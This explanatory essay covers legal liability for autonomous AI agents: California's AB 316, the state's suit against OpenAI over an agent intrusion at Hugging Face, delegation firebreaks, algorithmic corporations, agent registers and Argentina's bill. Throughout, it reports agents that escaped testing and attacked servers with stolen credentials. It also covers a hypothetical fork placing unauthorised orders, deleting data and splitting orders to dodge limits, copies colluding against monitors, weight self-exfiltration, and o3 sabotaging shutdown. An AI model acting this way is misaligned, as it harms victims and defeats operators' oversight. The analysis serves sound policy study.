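AB 316, the California statute that stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system, according to Srinivasan on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog. In California, Alice's company could not escape Bob's claim by arguing that 7a was a fork nobody had asked for and that it had made its own decision.

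AB 316 removes one defence, but the victim must still prove the claim. The company may argue that its agents weren't involved, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law doesn't help a victim who can't connect the deletion to the company. It is most useful once the shared key has been traced to an operator, because the operator can't then blame an unidentified copy.

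### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later. Because the state blames the companies for how they tested their models and what they told the public, it doesn't need to identify which agent broke into any particular server.

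The state relies on two laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares. These are allegations, and no court has found them to be true:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack foreseeable.
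- It misled customers and the public about its safeguards and monitoring.
- It missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

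OpenAI acknowledges that the test continued after the alert of 27 June, which supports part of the case. But the complaint also asserts that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which its own alert of 19 July came before the two companies compared evidence.

The state wants court orders that stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. Xinhua describes restitution as the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. That probably wouldn't cover what Hugging Face spent on repairs, since OpenAI never received that money. Penalties go to public funds. If the state wins, Hugging Face could still go uncompensated for the attack unless it sues or reaches a settlement.

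OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed the suit in the press, saying that the state seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident and to stronger safeguards. Pusateri didn't blame the agents, so AB 316 doesn't exclude this defence. It might matter in court if other labs' practices help to show what precautions were reasonable.

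The case is at an early stage, with no known ruling. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported Bonta's description of the claims.

### What counts as one violation

California seeks 2,500 dollars from each defendant per violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a million people received a misleading statement.

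| One violation for each... | Number | One defendant pays | Two defendants pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Alleged loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Event in the log that Hugging Face analysed | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Person who received a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

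The law doesn't define a violation, so courts choose a unit that fits the case. In *People v Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about encyclopaedia salespeople, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per customer who had heard false statements, rather than one per statement. The amount per violation is a maximum, and judges consider the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's assets when setting the penalty.

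The number of agents would be a poor basis for penalties. The same 17,000 requests would bring one penalty if a single agent sent them and 700 if 700 agents divided them up. A court would also have to decide whether a fork is another agent, and a company could reduce its penalties by not recording forks. The company's own decisions and statements seem a better unit, since the law concerns business practices. The state could count those without knowing how many agents there were.

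### Agents from several companies

When an orchestrator brings in agents from other companies during a task, the victim may not be able to identify the responsible company, let alone the responsible copy. Srinivasan describes an orchestrator from company X that passes work to an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z. Nobody chose this combination beforehand, and the harm may come from the agents' interaction rather than from any one of them.

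Srinivasan finds problems with three established doctrines:

- The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts. Here an agent selected them, so it is unclear whether the coordinator's developer assembled the product.
- An employer's liability depends on a principal who authorised the agent's acts, and that chain breaks when agents delegate across companies.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but to divide the fault they need a record of what each agent received and passed on.

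The argument about employers is overstated, because employers are also liable for many acts they never authorised, as long as the employee was doing the job. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. The quoted wording seems to deny the defence to all three, but the law has no rule for dividing the loss.

To fill these gaps, Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs whenever one agent hands work to another, an identity standard that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules on who pays. One option is to presume that the coordinator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise, which would give Bob somebody to sue at once. But this would be hard on a developer whose customer had connected the coordinator to unreliable agents, so it seems better to start by presuming that the operator who allowed those connections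 is responsible.

### Liability firebreaks and Alice's order

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes using contracts to keep responsibility from weakening along a chain of delegation. If company A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A recovers its losses from B even if C was at fault, and B then recovers from C. But in a long chain, the person who set the task can't reasonably check every agent, and one bankrupt company can interrupt the series of claims.

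One proposal is a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for acts that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade.

If Agent 7 runs inside Alice's company, accepting liability for fork 7a doesn't change who pays. The agent has no money and can't be sued, so the company still bears the loss. Only the option to stop and ask has any effect there. If an outside purchasing firm runs Agent 7, the firm can promise to bear the loss, which gives it a reason to weigh the risk against the burden of asking.

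Suppose one order in 200 is wrong, a wrong order costs half its value to fix, and asking Alice costs 10 euros of her time. For the 40,000-euro order, the firm's expected loss is 20,000 / 200 = 100 euros, so it should ask her. For a 1,000-euro order, the expected loss is 2.50 euros, so the firm should accept the risk. The two costs are equal for a 4,000-euro order.

| Position of the firebreak | What happens to 7a's order | Main weakness |
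|---|---|---|
| Wherever an agent forks | 7 stops before it creates 7a, or the firm answers for 7a | An unreported fork passes unnoticed |
| Between Alice's company and the firm | The firm accepts the loss or asks Alice | The promise is worth only what the firm can pay |
| At every order above 4,000 euros | 7a stops and asks | 7a can split the purchase into smaller orders |

The spending threshold is the best of these for the original order, provided that a gateway outside the agents enforces it and adds up related orders. It works even when the gateway can't tell which copy is making the request. The threshold wouldn't have saved Bob's photographs. To prevent that loss, the company would need a separate safeguard before deletions.

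A firebreak also leaves some risk with Alice's company. The firm's promise protects the company, but neither the supplier nor Bob agreed to it, so either can still sue the company. In case a firm can't pay, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts a task deposit money as security beforehand, and they also see a role for insurers.

If agents can ask a person for approval, they may send so many requests that the person approves them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is there mainly to take the blame. If Alice has to approve 200 orders a day, her approval will be clear in the record, but it will be weak evidence of who made the decision.

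### Developers, operators or users

European politicians disagree about whether the new directive is enough. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new rules that would make AI companies answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development too. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have brought harm before a product's release into the debate.

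The case for making developers pay is that only they can correct a fault in the weights, and one correction can reach every hosted copy. A developer that pays nothing for accidents also has a reason to release models too early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a narrower form of liability that would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act and needs less regulation. The cost of new rules is a fair concern, but the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and gives Bob no right to compensation. A better objection to developer liability is that developers don't choose the tools, keys and spending limits. If they had to pay for every customer's mistakes, they might refuse risky but useful work or charge careful customers more to cover the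 mistakes of others.

Operators do make those choices, and they can keep the logs. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for whoever deploys an agent or runs a swarm's orchestrator as an open legal question. They warn that it could discourage the use of agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Liability is meant to discourage some use, since a company that can't afford to pay for the harm its 1,000 agents are likely to cause should run fewer of them. But if nobody can estimate the risk, insurers can't price it, and useful projects may stop along with reckless ones.

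Placing the loss on users, as JPMorgan does with customers who hand over their credentials, encourages them to be careful about which agents they trust. This makes sense when a user ignores a clear warning, but it works badly when a hidden sub-agent causes the harm, because the user can't see the copies or change how they behave. It also does nothing for Bob, who never chose to use an agent.

The operator should probably pay the victim first, then recover the money from the developer if the fault lies in the model. The shared credentials usually identify the operator, so the victim can claim without knowing which copy acted. The operator would need good logs to show that the model was at fault, and without them it would have to bear the loss itself.

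## Making AI agents answer through legal entities and registers

Victims can get compensation from an operator only if they can find it and it has money. Making it pay may also do little to change how its agents behave. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to reach AI agents more directly, through companies that AIs run or a register that lists every agent. Others think such schemes would mostly help people escape responsibility.

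### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying an AI agent. One, thin identity, ties each act to a human whom a court could hold responsible. The supplier has established thin identity if it can trace the 40,000-euro order to Alice's company and the people behind it, even if it never learns that 7a exists. Banks collect similar information about their customers so that investigators can trace payments.

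Thick identity picks out lasting AI actors with stable, coherent goals. A separate name doesn't give 7a thick identity. Someone would also have to establish whether 7 and 7a behave as two parties, each pursuing its own ends, or as parts of one. Arbel and colleagues count any set of AI processes as an agent if it behaves as though it were pursuing fairly coherent goals, without claiming that AIs are conscious or have feelings.

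### The argument for deterring AI agents directly

Arbel and colleagues accept that humans should often be liable for what their agents do. Their argument that this isn't enough has five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals that no person fully chose. Training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent reads all shape them.
2. People can't check every decision an agent makes, because the checking would cost more than the agent saves.
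3. Liability can't make people prevent harm that they had no practical way to prevent. Some of those responsible will also be abroad, dead or without money.
4. AI agents adjust to costs. An agent that changes tools when one is too slow should also avoid an act that would cost it resources it needs.
5. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goal.

They conclude that the law must be able to penalise AI agents as well as humans, and that it needs thick identity to target the penalties. Otherwise, they argue, it would resemble a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for a murder by an employee but could never punish the employee.

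The Hugging Face intrusion supports the first two premises, since nobody had told the agents to attack. It gives less support to the third, because people had a practical chance to prevent the harm. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the first data disclosure and let the test continue.

The third premise also understates what strict liability can do. Arbel and colleagues say that making a human pay deters nothing if that human had no practical way to prevent the harm. This is true of the single act, but liability can still affect the company's decisions about how many agents to run and which tools to give them.

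The fourth premise needs more evidence. Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive simulation that lets readers change the legal payoffs and see how language models respond. But a model that reacts to a penalty described in its instructions may still ignore a lawsuit that would come months after its process ends. Fork 7a may exist for only a few minutes, so a later judgment would affect its choices only if it would harm something the fork is working towards.

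A story about identical twins illustrates the fifth premise. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Then Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, because Betty remains free to carry on for both. A court would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as one in the second. It would face the same choice with 7 and 7a, and it couldn't decide from their names and keys.

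### Algorithmic corporations

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

An A-corp would act through a digital certificate, whereas an ordinary company acts through people its shareholders, directors and managers have appointed. One AI manager would start with an owner key, which would let it spend the A-corp's money or sign its contracts. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs and withdraw them later. Any act with a valid certificate would be the A-corp's, and an act without one would have no legal effect. The A-corp couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise no AI actor other than the A-corp.

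A public register would store the keys and could also list what each key permits. If the people who own Alice's company set up an A-corp for restocking, the register might contain this:

```
A-corp 30518     owners: the shareholders of Alice's company
  orchestrator   owner key, no limit
  sub-agent 7    orders up to 5,000 euros, until 11:00
```

If 7a signs the 40,000-euro order with a copy of 7's key, the supplier's check fails because the order exceeds that key's limit. An order for 4,900 euros would pass and bind the A-corp, although nobody could tell from the key whether 7 or 7a had signed it. The 40,000-euro order would also bind the A-corp if 7a had copied the owner key.

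The supplier would always know which entity to sue, but it might recover less than it would today. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have put in. Suppose the A-corp has 10,000 euros and one of its agents causes the 60,000-euro loss to the supplier's database. The supplier might collect only 10,000 euros. If Alice's company had run the agents itself, the supplier could have pursued all of that company's assets.

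They defend the limit as a way to encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still make owners pay if the owners gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Legislators could also remove the limit if it worked badly. A supplier can refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, but Bob, whose photographs the agent deleted, never had that choice. A minimum level of funding or compulsory insurance would protect him better.

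Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption of A-corps to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no say in which vehicle it is, a dishonest agent can claim to belong to an A-corp, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They argue that the law should eventually require agents to use A-corps for economically significant acts, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance and healthcare.

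### Whether scarce resources would produce coherent goals

Human ownership gives an A-corp thin identity. Arbel and colleagues rely on competition for resources to give it thick identity. An AI needs resources to reach almost any goal, and it can't run without computing power. If A-corps hold those resources, an AI with an owner key has good reason to share control only with AIs that would use the resources for the same goals.

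Suppose one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the owner key. It might let the Copenhagen copy compare the prices of cars to the airport, and trust it with more once it proved reliable. In return, it could let the Copenhagen copy use some of the A-corp's resources for its own purposes.

Some managers will trust the wrong AI, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects, run out of computing power and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals. A court could then deter an A-corp by threatening its assets, without knowing how many AIs it contained or what they were.

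This is a theory about how a market would develop, and it has several weak points. One is that a court can't take more than the A-corp owns. A penalty deters only if:

```
q × min(D, W) > g
```

Here q is the chance that a court will impose the penalty, D is the damages, W is the A-corp's wealth and g is what the act is worth to its goals. For example, a fraud might be worth 3,000 euros to the A-corp and lead to damages of 40,000 euros, with a 50% chance of a judgment.

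| The A-corp's wealth | Expected loss from the fraud | Does the penalty deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | 250 euros | No |
| 5,000 euros | 2,500 euros | No |
| 40,000 euros | 20,000 euros | Yes |

The penalty affects this choice only if the A-corp has more than 6,000 euros. A new or failing A-corp may have much less. Its owners could also let it go bankrupt and register another with the same model and saved context. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each new entity costs money, but they don't propose an amount.

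An AI might also secretly copy its weights to a machine outside the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues compare such weights to DNA in a test tube, harmless until someone runs them, and expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue. But an AI can get resources without buying them, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did by using stolen credentials and other people's servers. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 post by Anthropic on whether models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, withholding legal access to computing power would constrain AIs less.

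An A-corp's owner could also hide by paying someone with no assets to be listed in the register. Requiring owners to be disclosed is politically difficult even for ordinary companies. Many US states don't require limited liability companies to reveal their owners, and Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 US Treasury notice that exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

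Even honest owners can weaken the incentive. They may take the profits as dividends and close the A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect the A-corp's savings, because it may never use them. The theory works best if owners let their AIs keep a share of what the AIs earn, which many owners would presumably dislike.

Competition would also favour A-corps that survive, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp with a coherent goal could thrive on a profitable fraud that nobody detects. If its goal requires only one harmful act, it has no use for its assets afterwards. Arbel and colleagues name catastrophic one-off harms and criminals who switch identities as important objections, but don't return to either in their replies.

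### Replicants and collections

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues described in November 2026, would register the agents themselves. An agent would be an object in the register, not a legal person, and its entry would link it to at least one person or company that the law already recognises. AULA wouldn't put a new limited-liability company between the victim and the operator.

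Before a registered agent acts, software called a legal interlock compares the proposed act with the operator's signed instructions, which are written both as ordinary contract language and as code. The interlock can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a person. The supplier's own interlock checks the agent's credential against a signed record from the register.

Blycha and colleagues call any agent that another agent creates a replicant, whether it is an exact copy or a sub-agent with a different job. An agent and its replicants form a collection, and all their authority comes from one responsible person or company. Alice's 20 sub-agents and the fork 7a are replicants, and together with the orchestrator they make a collection of 22.

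The operator decides beforehand whether its agents may copy themselves, how often, for how many generations and on which machines. Each copy must have its own register entry, listed under its parent's, from its first action, and cannot have more authority than its parent. The operator can also set a joint spending limit for all its agents and their copies.

AULA also limits how many approval requests a collection can send to the person who supervises it. When requests exceed the limit, the interlock reduces the agents' permissions or stops further replication until that person catches up. An agent may not approve a request from its own replicant.

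If 7 forks without the operator's software detecting it, 7a will have no entry in the register. The supplier would still have a claim if its contract with the company makes the company liable for unregistered replicants. Bob isn't a party to that contract and might not be able to rely on it.

Like agent IDs, AULA can restrict what unregistered copies of an open-weight model get from others, but Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop people from running those copies. How much harm these restrictions would prevent is unknown. Blycha and colleagues plan to compare combinations of controls in a simulation.

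### What happens to a copy when its parent loses authority

When an operator withdraws an agent's authority under AULA, every credential derived from that agent's credential becomes invalid. This prevents the problem in OAuth token exchange where 7a could still have a working token after the company had revoked 7's. The effect on 7a depends on how it was created.

| How 7a was created | What it can present | What happens when the company withdraws 7's authority |
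|---|---|---|
| As a registered replicant | Its own credential, derived from 7's | The credential becomes invalid along with 7's |
| Without registration or a credential | Nothing | Nothing changes, because participating suppliers already refuse it |
| Without registration, but with a copy of 7's credential | 7's credential | Each supplier refuses it once the withdrawal reaches that supplier |

A supplier that hasn't heard about the withdrawal may keep accepting the credential until it expires, as with self-contained OAuth tokens. Special hardware could prevent 7a from copying 7's credential, but most agents run on machines without that hardware.

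The company may also be bound by orders that 7a places after losing its authority but before the supplier finds out, because apparent authority can last until the other party learns that the actual authority has ended. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court held a man bound by his agent's dealings with a trader who didn't know that the man's insanity had ended the agent's authority. A contract under AULA could treat a withdrawal as notice as soon as the system records it. Legislators would have to decide whether an entry in the register is enough notice for people outside the contract.

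### The case for keeping responsibility with people

Jack Balkin, a US legal scholar, wrote in 2015 that the important legal question about robots and AI is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. On this view, a court that has found the responsible person or company doesn't need to know what the AI's goals were. According to Arbel and colleagues, Desai and Riedl take a similar position, arguing that existing technical and commercial systems constrain agents substantially and that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy the agents.

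Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are becoming too independent for this. In 2025, Maarten Herbosch argued that AI agents need constant human consultation, which weakened the case for treating them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues reject his argument as dated, and developments since then support them on that point. For example, the team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for more than a day. But greater independence doesn't show that the agents themselves should be liable. It could equally be a reason to make their operators strictly liable.

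An A-corp also provides no money for victims beyond what its owners put in and what it earns. If the owners would have been liable anyway, victims gain little from the A-corp and may recover less, because it limits the owners' liability. Victims gain a claim on the A-corp's assets when careful owners would otherwise have owed nothing. Strict liability for owners would also let these victims recover, without limiting the owners' liability.

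In a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that their design exposes criminals because it publicly ties AI acts to known humans. They would also deny unregistered agents access to computing power and to large markets such as the United States.

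The two positions are closer than they seem. LoPucki's criminal wants an entity with no human behind it, but an A-corp is supposed to have humans behind it. An A-corp would be a poor tool for crime if countries enforced the ownership rules, but if one important country didn't, criminals could register there, and the A-corp's certificate might make them look more respectable.

### Argentina's plan for non-human corporations

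In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill that would create a new type of company for businesses run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill, which would replace a 1972 companies law, also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them through software, usually on a blockchain. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs in law.

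Under Argentina's draft, a non-human corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that, according to legal analyses of the draft, even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

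If the promoter is liable only for that early period, a supplier whose bill dates from a year later would have to rely on the company's assets. The representative could be someone who signs documents for a fee and has no control over the AI. An A-corp, by contrast, must always have human owners, though they too would normally risk only their investment.

As part of the government's case, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Even if that is true, it may not answer the critics, who also want to know who pays when something goes wrong. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering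 and jobs.

The bill had stalled, but a Senate committee took it up again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The government then decided to amend it, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). In New York in September, Milei promised the UN and business groups that AI companies would have limited liability (El Mostrador, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*).

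As far as is known, non-human corporations are not yet legal in Argentina. The plan to allow them was still a bill on 27 September, and no later vote is known. "Non-human corporations" (ABC Color, 2026), published that day, quoted experts who called the plan a leap into the void that would make the country a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

### Where one AI agent ends

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that share one root system. Each trunk looks like a separate tree because the others stay up if someone cuts it down, but the whole grove is also a single organism. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, uses the grove to show that the number of individuals can depend on why someone is counting. It considers several possible boundaries for an AI, and how to count 7 and 7a depends on which boundary is used.

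| What counts as one AI | Are 7 and 7a the same one? | Why the boundary is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Only until the fork | The AI's apparent personality can change partway through |
| A model | Yes, along with every other copy of the weights | The same weights can produce very different characters |
| A model family | Yes, along with earlier and later versions | Updates may gradually change almost everything about it |
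| A character, meaning a stable personality | Probably | Further training can recreate the character on other weights |
| AIs in general | Yes | The group includes rival companies' models |

A reader's comment below the essay adds the case of agents that combine several models. One model may leave notes and instructions for the next, so together they resemble an organisation more than a person. Alice's orchestrator and its sub-agents could be an example.

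The boundary matters when people rely on AIs to check each other. The essay offers the analogy of a person trying to make their two hands fence with toothpicks. A real fight is hard because one brain controls both hands. Copies of one model might likewise cooperate when they are supposed to compete, even without exchanging messages. The analogy isn't experimental evidence, but it is a reason for caution about letting 7 supervise 7a. AULA allows operators to require a different model for some of its checks, partly because copies may collude.

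Some experimental evidence suggests that the existence of copies affects how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which Palisade Research told AI models that a computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own. The more dramatic wording could also have increased resistance by itself.

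How much this uncertainty matters depends on the proposal:

| Proposal | Does it depend on finding where one AI agent ends? |
|---|---|
| Liability for people and companies | No, it needs only a link from the act to one of them |
| A-corps, for thin identity | No, the certificate identifies the A-corp |
| A-corps, for thick identity | Yes, though competition is supposed to find the boundary |
| AULA | No, the operator draws the boundary when it registers each agent |
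| Argentina's bill | No, the company is the party to the contract |
| Penalties aimed at a single AI agent | Yes |

Agent IDs, like AULA, draw a boundary by rule, which is enough for keeping records but not for deterrence. A court could have 7a deleted and its spending allowance withdrawn, but if 7 has the same goal and keeps its own allowance, it can place the order again. If their goals have diverged, punishing both would penalise 7 for something it had no reason to want. A claim for 40,000 euros against Alice's company has the same result whether or not the two agents share a goal.
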